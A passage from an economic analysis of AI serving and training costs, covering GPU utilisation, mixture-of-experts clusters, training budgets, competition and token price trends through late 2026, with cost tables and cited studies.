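Erdil compared the simpler version of the model with what companies were charging for open models in April 2024. The fastest seller using Nvidia GPUs was Fireworks, which offered Llama 3 8B at about 400 tokens per second for 20 cents per million tokens, and Llama 3 70B at about 150 tokens per second for 90 cents. With H100s at $2 an hour, Erdil concluded that sellers were charging less than twice the cost of renting the GPUs. On that estimate, more than 45 of the 90 cents charged for Llama 3 70B went on GPU rent, and the rest had to cover staff, idle hours and profit.

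The estimate depends on comparing price and cost at the same speed. The full model gives a cost of 27 cents for Llama 3 70B at 107 tokens per second. Fireworks' price of 90 cents would look like a threefold markup on that, but Fireworks was selling a faster service. The full model couldn't reproduce Fireworks' combination of speed and price without speculative decoding or a similar technique. An outsider who doesn't know which techniques a seller uses can easily be wrong about its costs by a factor of two.

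The evidence also covers only two models at one moment, and rent includes the GPU owner's profit. Even so, sellers of open models probably weren't charging many times their computing costs in 2024. The evidence doesn't show what companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic earn on their own models, which competitors can't copy and sell.

### Why low traffic raises the cost

All these figures assume that enough requests arrive to fill the batch. Patil measured what happens when they don't, by sending requests to an H100 at seven different rates, from 1 to 200 a second. Each request had a 512-token prompt and asked for a 256-token answer. The results for Llama 3.1 8B, at Microsoft's list price of $6.98 per GPU-hour, were:

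| Requests per second | Cost per million answer tokens | Typical wait for the first token |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $7.60 | 0.04 seconds |
| 5 | $1.54 | 0.04 seconds |
| 10 | $0.79 | 0.05 seconds |
| 25 | $0.37 | 0.11 seconds |
| 50 | $0.32 | 0.42 seconds |
| 100 | $0.31 | 2.6 seconds |

At one request per second, the GPU generates only about 255 tokens a second because there is no further demand. That is 4 percent of its peak, so each token costs 24 times as much as it would at full load. At $2.60 per GPU-hour, a million tokens would cost $2.83 at one request per second and 12 cents at full load. To reach even one request per second, a company with 3,000 employees would need each of them to send 29 requests a day, spread evenly around the clock.

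Across the three models Patil tested, the cost ranged from $0.21 to $15.25 per million tokens. The highest cost was for Mixtral 8x7B running on two GPUs and answering one request per second. The $6.98 price per GPU is half the price of a two-GPU machine and assumes somebody else pays for the other half, so a company that rents the whole machine for a one-GPU model would pay twice as much. Patil used random text and switched off the reuse of cached prompts, which makes the costs at heavy load somewhat too high. But the cost also fell with heavier traffic when prompts varied in length, and on the older A100 it fell by a factor of 7 to 11 between light and heavy traffic.

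Many services also can't achieve the costs in the bottom rows of the table, because at 100 requests per second the GPU has more work than it can do and users wait in a queue. Patil found that a GPU running Llama 3.1 8B could take no more than 25 requests per second if 99 percent of users were to get their first token within 0.3 seconds and later tokens at most 0.05 seconds apart. That limit raised the cost by 18 percent over the minimum. For Mixtral, the same requirement nearly doubled the cost, from 87 cents to $1.67.

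Large operators can fill quiet hours with other work. The Decoder reported in early 2025 that DeepSeek used all its servers to answer requests during the day and moved some to research and training at night, when demand dropped. The service occupied 227 servers on average, each with eight H800s, a version of the H100 made for China. Renting them at $2 per GPU-hour would have cost $87,072 a day. When generating output, each server produced about 14,800 tokens per second, a third less than in the LMSYS test. At $2.60 per GPU-hour, that comes to 39 cents per million tokens, which is probably a better guide to daily operation than the 26 cents from the LMSYS test.

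### Why larger clusters lower the cost

Mixture-of-experts models need far more simultaneous users than other models to use a GPU's full computing power. DeepSeek-R1 has 256 experts in a layer and sends each token to eight of them. If a server has 16 users, each expert gets half a token per pass on average, so when the GPU fetches an expert's parameters, it usually uses them for only one token. Yuan and Long calculate in *The Economics of AI Decoding Chips* that using an H100's full computing power takes about 148 users with an ordinary model and about 4,700 with DeepSeek-R1. A server with eight H100s only has enough memory to hold the model's notes on each conversation (the KV cache) for about 2,200 users.

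A cluster can get around this by giving each GPU just a few experts and sending it tokens from thousands of users. Each GPU then has more memory left for users' notes, and each expert gets enough tokens to be worth fetching. In the LMSYS test, 72 GPUs wrote answers for about 18,000 users at once, so an expert had several hundred tokens to work on in each round. Yuan and Long compare the cost of running DeepSeek-R1 at different scales:

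| GPUs | Users | Cost per million answer tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 16, at 17 tokens per second each | $21 |
| 8 | 100, at 6 tokens per second each | $9.41 |
| 96 | Thousands | $0.26 |
| 96 to 320 | Thousands | $0.20 to $0.30 |

The cost per million tokens falls about eightyfold, from $21 in the first row to 26 cents on the 96-GPU cluster, and then hardly changes up to 320 GPUs. Two servers with plenty of users and good software achieve most of this reduction. When LMSYS ran the model on pairs of servers as a baseline, without spreading the experts out, each server produced about 4,300 tokens per second, or $1.36 per million at $21 an hour. Spreading the experts across the cluster provides the last fivefold reduction. The cluster's users get only about ten tokens a second, though, against 17 for users of the single server.

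Yuan and Long have a reason to stress how badly a single GPU server performs, because their paper argues for a rival chip from a company called Skymizer. But their main point doesn't depend on that chip. The 96 GPUs cost $4.2 million, and they produce tokens at 26 cents per million only while thousands of people are using them. At a tenth of that traffic, the tokens would cost about $2.60 per million.

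Adding GPUs without adding users can raise the cost per token. When Patil ran Mixtral on four A100s instead of two, output rose by a third but the hourly bill doubled, so the cost of a million tokens went from 87 cents to $1.30.

### When one more request is free and when it needs another GPU

A request that arrives while the batch has room joins the next pass. The GPU has to fetch the parameters for that pass anyway, so the extra request adds only a little arithmetic and its own stored context. It adds no hardware cost, and the additional electricity may cost less than the average of 1.25 cents per million tokens. *Characterization of Request and Token Energy Costs for LLM Inference Workloads* (2026) divides the energy used in inference into a fixed amount and an amount for each generation step, which the whole batch shares.

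The first few users of a server add much more to the power bill than later ones. If the example server draws 5 kilowatts for only 16 users of DeepSeek-R1, it generates about a million tokens an hour, and electricity alone costs about a dollar per million. A seventeenth user adds tokens but barely changes the power draw. Short-run marginal cost is therefore highest when the server starts up and very low while the batch is filling.

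The free capacity ends when the GPUs run out of memory for users' notes, or when one more request would make everybody's answers too slow. The operator then needs another copy of the model. *From Hype to ROI* calculates the number of GPUs by multiplying the number needed to hold one copy by the number of copies needed to meet demand. Both are whole numbers, so the cost rises in steps.

Suppose one server runs DeepSeek-R1 at its limit of 620 tokens per second and demand rises to 650. The operator needs a second server, which raises the bill from $21 an hour to $42. The extra 30 tokens per second come to 108,000 an hour, so they cost about $194 per million. The next 590 tokens per second cost almost nothing. The operator could avoid adding the server by letting users wait in a queue, or by sending the overflow to a company that sells tokens.

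The steps matter less to a larger operator. A company with a thousand full servers that buys one more raises both its costs and its capacity by 0.1%, so its additional tokens cost about as much as its average token. Even large companies face some big steps. Running DeepSeek's largest models at full efficiency takes about 320 GPUs, and each block of that size costs $14 million at the example server's price.

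## Is training a one-time cost, like writing a program?

On a large cluster, a million tokens from DeepSeek-V3 can cost 26 cents to produce, not counting the cost of making the model. Training a single model is a one-time cost, like writing a program, and a company can spread it over ever more users. But a company that wants to keep selling tokens has to keep training new models.

### What a training budget contains

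The quoted cost of training a model is usually that of the final run, the long computation that produces the released model. Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024), in *The rising costs of training frontier AI models*, estimated that the final run of OpenAI's GPT-4 in 2022 used up about $40 million of hardware and electricity. Hardware for the whole project, including experiments, failed attempts and testing, cost about $90 million, not counting researchers' pay. Across the four models the study broke down this way, hardware made up 47 to 65 percent of the total cost, staff 29 to 49 percent and energy 2 to 6 percent. Those shares would put GPT-4's full cost between $140 million and $190 million.

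OpenAI has not published a breakdown, so the study inferred the cost of GPT-4's experiments from a few other developers' disclosures. It estimated that a project needs 1.2 to 4 times as much computing as its final run. Later accounts suggest a much larger multiple. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) compares three companies' spending on research computing with the cost of the training runs that produced their released models. Two of the three, MiniMax and Z.ai, are Chinese developers that disclosed their spending when they listed in Hong Kong in January 2026.

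| Company and period | Spending on research computing | Share spent on final runs |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax, October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai, July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

The rest went to trial runs at various scales, artificial training data, basic research and models the companies never released. Some of that work will help later models, which partly explains why the final run's share is so much smaller here than in the 2024 study. Experiments also leave GPUs idle more often than a final run does, so the final run's share of the computation is larger than its share of the spending.

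Part of training now consists of generating tokens. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many problems, a program checks the attempts, and the developer adjusts the model to make successful approaches more likely. The model generates every attempt token by token, so this stage has the same costs as inference and uses the GPU's arithmetic capacity just as poorly.

### Three prices for one training run

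The $40 million for GPT-4's final run covers only the value that the hardware lost during the run. Cottier and colleagues estimate that buying the hardware would have cost $800 million, twenty times as much. For the models in the study, renting the same GPU-hours would have cost about twice as much, on average, as the hardware's loss in value.

To work out the rent, an outsider needs the number of GPU-hours. If the developer doesn't publish it, Denain and Wu estimate it from the amount of arithmetic:

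GPU-hours = operations ÷ (the GPU's peak operations per second × share of the peak achieved × 3,600)

Training the 100-billion-parameter model from the earlier example takes 6 trillion trillion operations. An H100 can do about 1,000 trillion a second, and Denain and Wu assume that pre-training, the stage in which a model learns from existing text, runs at 15 to 35 percent of that speed. The run would take 4.8 to 11.2 million GPU-hours and cost $12.5 million to $29 million at the example server's $2.60 per GPU-hour.

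BLOOM, an open model that an international group of researchers trained in 2022, is one of the few large models with a published number of GPU-hours. It used 1,161,261 GPU-hours on Nvidia A100s, the generation before the H100. Cottier and colleagues estimate the rent at $1.99 million, or about $1.71 per GPU-hour. They used the rate for customers who commit for three years, because large developers negotiate prices well below the posted ones.

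An owner would count only the value the cluster lost during the run, plus a little for electricity. BLOOM's developers used 384 A100s. The study's figures are $15,000 for each chip, another 66 percent for the rest of the server, and then 23 percent of that total for the network, so the whole cluster would have cost about $11.8 million new. The study assumes that GPUs lose 28 percent of their value each year as better ones come out, so the cluster would have been worth about $7 million when the run started in March 2022. It would have lost roughly another 11 percent, or $0.8 million, during the four-month run.

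| Measure | BLOOM | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Value the hardware lost during the run, plus electricity | $0.8 million | $40 million |
| Rent for the GPU-hours | $1.99 million | About $80 million, if the average ratio holds |
| Purchase of the whole cluster | About $11.8 million | $800 million |

Cottier and colleagues checked BLOOM's training cost against the project's budget. The project had a €3 million grant, and the final training run used 37 percent of the project's energy, which suggests the run cost about $1.2 million, between the first two figures. For models trained on GPUs, they consider their estimates of lost value accurate only to within a factor of three or four.

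Buying the cluster costs much more than renting it for one run because a run takes months and the hardware lasts for years. Afterwards the owner can use the cluster for another run or to serve customers. The purchase price matters to anyone asking who can afford to enter the business, and the rent matters to a developer without its own GPUs. The rent is also the better guide for an owner when other customers are waiting, because the owner gives up that rent by using the cluster for its own run.

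### How fast the cost has grown

OpenAI's GPT-2 cost about $50,000 to train, GPT-3 $2.1 million and GPT-4 $41 million, according to Epoch AI figures quoted in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025). Cottier and colleagues found that the amortized cost of a frontier training run had grown 2.4 times a year since 2016, and they expected it to pass $1 billion by 2027. Cost grew more slowly than the amount of computing, which rose four to five times a year according to *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026), because each operation became cheaper.

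Estimates of training costs for 2026 differ. Poleg's *The price of the frontier*, using Epoch AI's database, puts the most expensive run as of July 2026 at about ten times the cost of GPT-4, or hundreds of millions of 2023 dollars. The record has about doubled each year since GPT-4, slower than the trend up to 2024. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) also puts training programmes in the hundreds of millions, and cites projections of $1 billion to $3 billion per model by late 2027. *Memory Scarcity, Open Models, and the Restructuring of the AI Industry, 2026-2030* (2026) starts from $1.5 billion in 2026.

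The lower estimates are consistent with hardware costs. A cluster of 100,000 GPUs, a typical size for frontier work in 2026, costs $3 billion to $5 billion according to *Sovereign by necessity?*, and would cost $4.4 billion at the example server's price. Using all of it for a three-month run would cost about $560 million at $2.60 per GPU-hour. The estimates are also well below the predictions that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made in 2024. He expected runs to cost close to $1 billion that year and up to $10 billion within two more years.

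*Memory Scarcity, Open Models, and the Restructuring of the AI Industry, 2026-2030* projects a cost of $18 billion per training run by 2030. It assumes that developers use 2.5 times as much computing each year and the cost of each operation falls by 25 percent a year, so the cost of a run grows almost 1.9 times annually. If a memory shortage limits the fall to 10 percent, the projection rises to $38 billion. Both figures depend on computing use continuing to grow at that rate, and the slower growth in Poleg's chart is a reason to treat them with caution.

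Total computing budgets, which also cover experiments and serving customers, have grown faster than the cost of the largest training run. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts Anthropic's spending on computing and infrastructure at $433 million in all of 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026.

### Why the cost comes back

A program written ten years ago can still earn money if it does its job, but a model loses customers as soon as a better or cheaper one is available, usually within months. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the best open model on its cybersecurity index in October 2026, Z.ai's GLM-5.3, matched the scores of the best closed models from six to seven months earlier. Once customers can download an equally good model, the original developer can't charge much more than the cost of running it.

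Suppose a final run costs $400 million and the developer sells a trillion tokens a day. If the model stays on sale for five years, training adds 22 cents to the cost of a million tokens. If it stays on sale for six months, training adds $2.20. Doubling sales would halve either figure, as it would for software. But if the final run is only a tenth of the spending on research computing, as at OpenAI in 2024, the developer would need about $22 per million tokens to recover all that spending in six months.

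Rivals can catch up cheaply partly because of distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers to a large number of questions. The rival gets examples of good work without having to find out how to produce them. Denain and Wu report that, according to Anthropic, MiniMax extracted over 13 million exchanges from Anthropic's Claude models. If each exchange came to 2,000 tokens at $10 per million, they would have cost about $260,000 in total, or about 0.2% of the $141 million that MiniMax spent on research computing in a year.

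Followers also learn from publications and rumours, or from knowing that something is possible. They should therefore need fewer experiments and spend a larger share of their research computing on final runs. MiniMax's share of 22.6 percent fits this prediction, but Z.ai's 12.3 percent does not. MiniMax's share also drops to about 12 percent if its Hailuo video models are excluded, although that figure is a lower bound. Denain and Wu consider three companies too few to show whether the prediction holds.

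Followers can also start from an open model. *Memory Scarcity, Open Models, and the Restructuring of the AI Industry, 2026-2030* estimates that the cost of matching the previous generation of leading models this way is falling from tens of millions of dollars towards a few million. It expects the leaders to become something like luxury-car makers, recovering their costs from the minority of customers who need the best model, while open models serve everyone else.

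### Does AI only look like a natural monopoly?

A natural monopoly is a market that one firm can serve more cheaply than two or more firms could. Railways are the classic example, because a second line between the same towns doubles the cost of the track without adding passengers. The legal scholar Tejas Narechania has argued that AI may be another, since the average cost of answering a question keeps falling as a firm grows. Goldstein and Salib (2026) reply in their Minnesota Law Review essay, *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly*, that AI only looks like one.

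Goldstein and Salib imagine a factory that can make all the ping-pong balls the world wants. If a rival built a second factory, competition would push the price down to marginal cost and neither owner would recover the investment, so nobody has much reason to build it. But if the first factory is at capacity and customers want more, a newcomer may be able to add the next factory as cheaply as the first owner could. Competition therefore depends on the size of the fixed cost relative to the market. Goldstein and Salib cite speculation that GPT-5 cost about $1 billion to train, and compare this with about $5 billion for answering ChatGPT's users and more than $13 billion in expected revenue for OpenAI in 2025.

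That comparison understates the fixed cost because it counts only the training run. OpenAI spent $5 billion on research computing in 2024. Epoch AI estimates from press reports that Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on research computing and $2.7 billion on inference in 2025, when its revenue was $4.5 billion. By that estimate, the research computing needed to stay at the frontier cost Anthropic about as much as its revenue.

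Goldstein and Salib's argument about followers is stronger. They cite an Epoch AI estimate that the cost of training a model to a given standard halves every eight months, so a rival could match a $100 million model for $12.5 million two years later. They point out that if the cost of laying track had fallen that fast in the nineteenth century, a competitor could soon have built a second railway and undercut the first. Meanwhile, the cost of the leading training run has roughly doubled every nine months on Cottier and colleagues' trend, so staying ahead keeps getting more expensive.

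Goldstein and Salib cite DeepSeek-V3, which outperformed GPT-4 and cost just over $5 million to train, against more than $100 million for GPT-4. This somewhat exaggerates the gap, because DeepSeek's figure covers only the rent for the final run, not the research before it, and the comparable figure for GPT-4 is probably nearer $80 million. Goldstein and Salib reply that OpenAI had research costs too, and that now that DeepSeek has done the research, anyone can repeat the result for about $5 million.

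Goldstein and Salib doubt that the extra data a company collects from having more users will give it a lasting advantage. They argue that progress now depends less on users' conversations than on reinforcement learning, which relies on practice problems that engineers build.

### What more users do dilute

Growth has still improved the leaders' finances. Citing Anthropic's stock-market filing, Tully (2026) reports in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* that the company earned less than 70 cents for each dollar it spent on computing in the last quarter of 2025. In the second quarter of 2026, it earned about $2.08 for each dollar, or $11.6 billion against $5.6 billion spent on computing.

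Selling tokens now looks fairly similar to selling software. Downing (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, reports that Anthropic spent $8.9 billion on computing in the first half of 2026, less than a third of it on serving customers. That is under $3 billion, or less than 19 cents per dollar of its $16.3 billion revenue.

Most of the $8.9 billion went to research, so Anthropic spent more on research computing in six months than Epoch AI estimates it spent in all of 2025. R&D World puts the company's total research spending for the half-year at $9.74 billion, more than Merck, Eli Lilly or Pfizer spent. But drug companies have patents that keep imitators away for years.

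A software company can stop developing a program and go on selling the last version, sometimes for a long time. If Anthropic stopped training, it would need less than half as much computing, but customers would start leaving once a rival's model was better. It also wouldn't save the full cost of the computing it no longer needed. According to Tully, Anthropic has signed contracts worth $630 billion for computing capacity and equipment, and it has to pay about 70 percent of that whether or not it uses what it has reserved.

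## How far have token prices fallen, and what limits the fall?

In March 2023, OpenAI's GPT-4 was the best model on sale and cost $37.50 per million tokens, counting three prompt tokens for every answer token. By December 2024, Microsoft's small model Phi 4 beat GPT-4 on a test of PhD-level science questions and cost 12 cents per million tokens, about 1/310 as much. The best models on sale in November 2026 cost $16 on the same measure, a bit less than half of GPT-4's price.

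People who say AI is rapidly getting cheaper usually mean the price of a fixed level of ability, as in the Phi 4 comparison. The price of the best model has gone up and down, and has fallen much less.

### The price of a fixed level of ability

Epoch AI tracked this price on six benchmarks (standard tests for models) over about three years. It used the scores of well-known models as thresholds, listed the successively cheaper models that reached each one, and estimated how fast the price fell each year. The price of matching GPT-4's score on the science questions fell 40-fold a year. Across all thresholds, the rate ranged from 9-fold to 900-fold a year.

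These rates depend on the fitted curve and on short periods. The actual prices of GPT-4 and Phi 4, 21 months apart, imply a fall of about 27-fold a year. The 900-fold rate seems to come from matching GPT-4o on the same science questions, where the price fell from $7.50 to 12 cents in seven months. It extends that pace to a whole year. Epoch AI itself warns that the fastest falls are the most recent and may not continue.

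A model that matches GPT-4 on one exam may be worse at other things, but prices have also fallen for models that people rate as highly as GPT-4. By October 2024, a Google model that cost 7 cents per million tokens had matched GPT-4's rating on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two answers.

Prices fell more slowly for harder problems. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites research showing that the cost of a correct answer, counting failed attempts, fell 24.5-fold a year on MATH 500, a set of mathematics problems, but only 3.2-fold a year on the harder AIME 2024 competition.

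### Prices by tier

Du finds much slower declines. Du collected 62 list prices from 2020 to early 2026, sorted the models into three tiers by price and market position, and fitted this curve to each tier:

P(t) = P₀ × e^(−λt)

P is the price of a million prompt tokens, t is the time in years and λ is the rate of decline. The price halves every 0.69 ÷ λ years.

| Tier | Models | Time for the price to halve | Fall per year | Share of price variation explained |
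|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economy | 23 | 1.10 years | 47% | 19% |
| Mid | 25 | 1.55 years | 36% | 31% |
| Flagship | 12 | 3.59 years | 18% | 3% |

Du compares these rates with Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. By that standard, token prices in the two lower tiers fell faster than the cost of computing, while flagship prices followed no clear trend.

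Averaging prices within each tier hides most of the fall that Epoch AI measured. When a 15-cent model matches last year's $10 flagship, the price of that ability drops by a factor of almost 70, but the average price in each tier may not change. Du also sorted the models inconsistently. The mid tier is supposed to cover prices from 50 cents to $5, yet its curve starts at $61, and Du uses GPT-4, at $30, as an example of both the mid tier and the flagship tier. The flagship sample starts in March 2024 and would probably have shown a steeper fall if it had included GPT-3 and GPT-4.

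### Altman's tenfold claim

Sam Altman said in a July 2025 talk at the Federal Reserve that the cost of a unit of intelligence had fallen more than tenfold in each of the previous five years (Lichtenberg 2025, *‘Intelligence too cheap to meter’ is AI’s next frontier, Sam Altman says*).

If prices had fallen tenfold a year, GPT-3's level of ability, which cost $60 per million tokens in June 2020, would have cost 0.06 cents by mid-2025, a 100,000-fold fall. The lowest price for it in Epoch AI's data is 7 cents, in October 2024, a fall of almost fivefold a year. Even in March 2026, the cheapest of the 318 models in Du's sample cost 1 cent per million tokens.

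The claim does fit token prices for GPT-4's level of ability in 2023 and 2024. Altman may also have meant OpenAI's own costs, which could have fallen faster than its prices, but OpenAI doesn't publish them.

### What models cost in late 2026

The best model available has often been a larger one, or one that does more computation per answer. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues point out in *The Price of Progress* (2025) that much of the progress on benchmarks required more expensive models. OpenAI charged $5 per million prompt tokens for GPT-4o in May 2024 and $75 for GPT-4.5 nine months later.

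The list prices below are per million tokens and come from the web pages of OpenAI, Anthropic (*Pricing*), Google Cloud, Kimi (a brand of the Chinese company Moonshot) and DeepSeek (*Models & Pricing*). The DeepSeek prices date from August and the others from November or December.

| Model | Prompt tokens | Answer tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra | $8.00 | $40.00 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, Gemini 4 Argon, Gemini 4 Carbon | $4.00 | $20.00 |
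| Gemini 4 Neon, Kimi K3 (open) | $3.00 | $15.00 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5, GPT-6.2 Sol | $2.00 | $10.00 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro (open), peak hours | $1.32 | $3.96 |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | $1.00 | $5.00 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash (open), peak hours | $0.44 | $1.32 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 (short prompts), GPT-6 Luna | $0.10 | $0.50 |

Open models are no longer always the cheapest. Claude Haiku 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna, both closed, cost less than DeepSeek's cheaper model, even at its off-peak rates.

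Speed also affects the price. A million answer tokens from GPT-6.2 Astra cost $20 if the customer can wait, $40 at the standard speed and $120 at the fastest speed. The price for the fastest speed will rise to $240 in March 2027.

### Price rises in 2026

Some prices rose during the year. On 16 August, DeepSeek raised the price of a million V4 Flash answer tokens from 28 cents to $1.32 in peak hours and 66 cents at other times (Rai, 2026, *DeepSeek increases prices for AI services by multiple times*). The V4 Pro price rose from 87 cents to $3.96 in peak hours and $1.98 at other times. The peak rate applies only 35 hours a week, so a customer with steady traffic would pay about 80 cents on average for V4 Flash, nearly three times the old price.

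Part of the V4 Pro price increase may have been the end of a discount. *DeepSeek V4 pricing, verified* (karozieminski, 2026) found that some price trackers still listed its answer tokens at $3.48 in early August, when customers were paying 87 cents. If $3.48 was the original list price, the new peak rate is only 14 percent above it.

Google charged half price for Gemini 4 Argon and Carbon until the end of November, and the prices of its recent Flash models will double on 1 January 2027, when a similar promotion ends. But some of its smaller models became more expensive without any promotion ending. For example, a million prompt tokens cost 50 cents for Gemini 3 Flash and $1.50 for Gemini 3.5 Flash.

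The cost of processing a text can also rise while the price per token stays the same. Anthropic says that since Opus 4.7, its models split text in a way that can produce up to 35 percent more tokens than before. Opus 4.1 costs 3.75 times as much per token as Opus 5.5, but only about 2.8 times as much for a text that becomes 35 percent more tokens in the newer model.

Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists the company's best model at 20 percent less than Fable 5.1. Haiku 5.5 costs an eighth as much per token as Haiku 3.5 did.

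### Why prices fell

Du attributes the fall almost entirely to better models and software. In Du's breakdown, GPU hardware accounts for −0.9 percent of the cost reduction, meaning it pushed costs up very slightly. The residual, which is whatever equipment, labour and energy don't account for, makes up 103.7 percent. Economists call this residual total factor productivity and often interpret it as technical progress. But Du's data are selling prices, so a seller accepting a smaller profit can also count as technical progress.

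Newer chips surely contributed something to the fall in token prices, but running DeepSeek on the GB200 instead of the H100 saves about 40 percent, much less than the falls that Epoch AI measured.

Much more of the fall comes from smaller and sparser models. GPT-3.5 cost $20 per million tokens in late 2022. Less than two years later, Llama 3.1 8B, with only 8 billion parameters, scored higher on a test of general knowledge and cost 10 cents per million tokens. Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) attributes gains like this partly to training small models on far more text than researchers used to think worthwhile.

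Mixture-of-experts models reduce computation further by using only a small fraction of their parameters for each token. Du calculates that this design cuts DeepSeek-V3's arithmetic 18-fold compared with an ordinary model of the same size, though nobody sold such a model. According to Doubleword's *DeepSeek V4 Flash 0731*, the newer V4 Flash uses 13 billion parameters per token, about a third as many as V3, and outperforms an early version of the larger V4 Pro.

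Serving software produced gains of a similar size. SGLang's developers raised output about fivefold on the same GPUs by spreading DeepSeek-V3's experts across a cluster. Operators also store parameters with fewer bits, which is called quantisation. SemiAnalysis reports that Moonshot trained Kimi K3 to work with four bits per parameter instead of the usual 16. A GPU can fetch four-bit parameters four times as fast. Each parameter needs at least one bit, so quantisation can provide at most another factor of four.

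Sellers also accepted thinner margins in at least some parts of the market. DeepSeek-V2 launched in May 2024 at 14 cents per million prompt tokens, and OpenAI's GPT-4o mini followed in July at 15 cents. Du tested every date in the series for a change in the trend and found the strongest evidence for one in May 2024. Du reports a 0.5 percent probability that this result is due to chance, but that figure is too low because it doesn't account for choosing the strongest result from many dates. The series also has only 16 prices before that date.

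Competition increased. Du, who had no sales data, estimates indirectly that OpenAI's share of the market fell from 65 to 34 percent in three years. DeepSeek's R1 cost 55 cents per million prompt tokens in early 2025, against $15 for OpenAI's o1, and Du concludes that o1's price reflected market power. That is plausible, but o1 may also have been a larger model that cost more to run.

Competition can lower token prices by shrinking sellers' margins, but once prices reach the cost of computing, they can fall further only if computing gets cheaper. Anthropic spent less than 19 cents of each dollar of revenue on serving customers in the first half of 2026, so competition alone could cut its prices about fivefold before they reached that cost.

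The fall in token prices may already have slowed. Du's index of model quality per dollar doubled in the year to early 2024, quadrupled during the rest of 2024 and then rose only 3.5 percent in 2025. But Du scores quality from 0 to 100, so the index can barely reflect improvements in models already near the top.

### How tokens get cheaper while GPU rents rise

The cost of a token falls whenever a GPU's output grows faster than its rent. Suppose an H100 rents for $2.60 an hour and produces 10 million tokens in that time, so a million tokens cost 26 cents. If the rent rises to $4 and better software raises output to 40 million tokens an hour, the cost falls to 10 cents per million.

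Cheaper tokens can push GPU rents up. A GPU that produces 10 million tokens an hour earns $6 an hour at 60 cents per million. If the price halves and the GPU's output quadruples, it earns $12 an hour, and the seller can afford to pay more for it. Rents rise if customers buy the additional tokens and new chips arrive slowly, as they did in 2026.

### Is there a floor?

Competition among sellers of the same open model should push its price towards the cost of compute. V4 Flash allows a rough test of this. It uses 13 billion parameters per token, compared with 37 billion for DeepSeek-V3. If output rises in proportion, its answer tokens cost about 9 cents per million to generate, compared with 26 cents for DeepSeek-V3.

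Doubleword, which hosts open models, charges 18 cents for an immediate answer, 14 cents for a delayed one and 9 cents if the customer can wait up to 24 hours. The lowest price is about equal to the estimated cost. That estimate assumes full batches and leaves out reading the prompts, for which Doubleword charges separately. A seller can nearly fill its batches by waiting for requests to accumulate.

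For V4 Pro, by contrast, the price in Doubleword's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813* matches DeepSeek's peak price for immediate answers and is half that for overnight work. Perhaps the larger model costs much more to run, or fewer companies compete to sell it.

A seller who rents GPUs can't charge less than cost for long. If it produces V3's tokens at 26 cents per million and charges 20, it loses 60 cents per GPU-hour. On 1,000 GPUs, that is $5.3 million a year. Investors may cover such losses for a while so the seller can win customers, but the price has to rise when the funding stops.

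An owner can charge less without running out of cash, but at 20 cents it gives up the same 60 cents an hour if another company would rent the GPU for $2.60. High rents therefore set a floor for owners' prices as well as renters'. If chips became plentiful and rents fell, the floor would fall too, towards the cost of electricity in a severe glut.

DeepSeek's peak price of $1.32 for V4 Flash is about 14 times the rough estimate of its cost, so compute costs alone probably don't explain it. The company described the pricing change as a way "to allocate resources more reasonably". A higher peak price encourages customers who can wait to use the model during quieter hours. Other sellers offered the same model for much less, but at least one of them, Doubleword, has limited capacity for immediate answers.

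### What another tenfold fall would take

If rent stays at $2.60 per GPU-hour, cutting the cost of DeepSeek-V3's output tokens from 26 cents to 2.6 cents per million would require each GPU to generate 100 million tokens an hour, or about 27,800 a second. The H100s in the SGLang test each generated 2,787 a second.

Better serving software alone can't close that gap. Each token takes about 74 billion arithmetic operations, and an H100 can do about 1,000 trillion a second, so it could produce at most 13,500 tokens a second even if memory never slowed it down. Calculating with one-byte numbers roughly doubles that limit to 27,000, still just short of a tenfold gain. A tenfold fall in price needs a better chip or a model that uses less arithmetic per token.

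The table combines existing gains. It assumes that a GB200 GPU costs 1.6 times as much per hour as an H100, as SemiAnalysis estimated, and that V4 Flash's output rises in proportion to the arithmetic it saves.

| Model and chip | Cost per GPU-hour | Answer tokens per second | Cost per million |
|---|---|---|---|
| V3 on the H100 (measured output) | $2.60 | 2,787 | 26 cents |
| V3 on the GB200 (measured output) | $4.16 | 7,583 | 15 cents |
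| V4 Flash on the H100 (estimated output) | $2.60 | 7,900 | 9 cents |
| V4 Flash on the GB200 (estimated output) | $4.16 | 21,600 | 5 cents |

Changing both the model and the chip makes tokens about five times cheaper, but these gains took more than a year. Altman's rate would require tokens to become ten times cheaper every year. If rents rose by half in the meantime, an H100 would have to produce 150 million tokens an hour instead of 100 million to reach 2.6 cents per million tokens.

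## Why do startups' AI bills rise while token prices fall?

For a company that pays by the token, three numbers determine the bill:

bill = price per token × tokens per task × number of tasks

A startup's AI bill rises when its token use grows faster than token prices fall. Suppose a startup sells software that answers customer-support emails. Over two years, the price of tokens falls by 90%. But the software now looks up orders and checks its own replies, so it uses 20 times as many tokens per email, and three times as many emails arrive. The startup therefore uses 60 times as many tokens, and its bill is six times as large.

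| | At first | Two years later | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price per million tokens | $10 | $1 | A tenth |
| Tokens per email | 5,000 | 100,000 | 20 times |
| Emails per month | 1,000 | 3,000 | 3 times |
| Monthly bill | $50 | $300 | 6 times |

The cost of answering one email has doubled, from 5 cents to 10. Three times as many emails should bring in about three times the revenue, but the bill is six times as large, so the startup has to charge more per email or accept a thinner margin.

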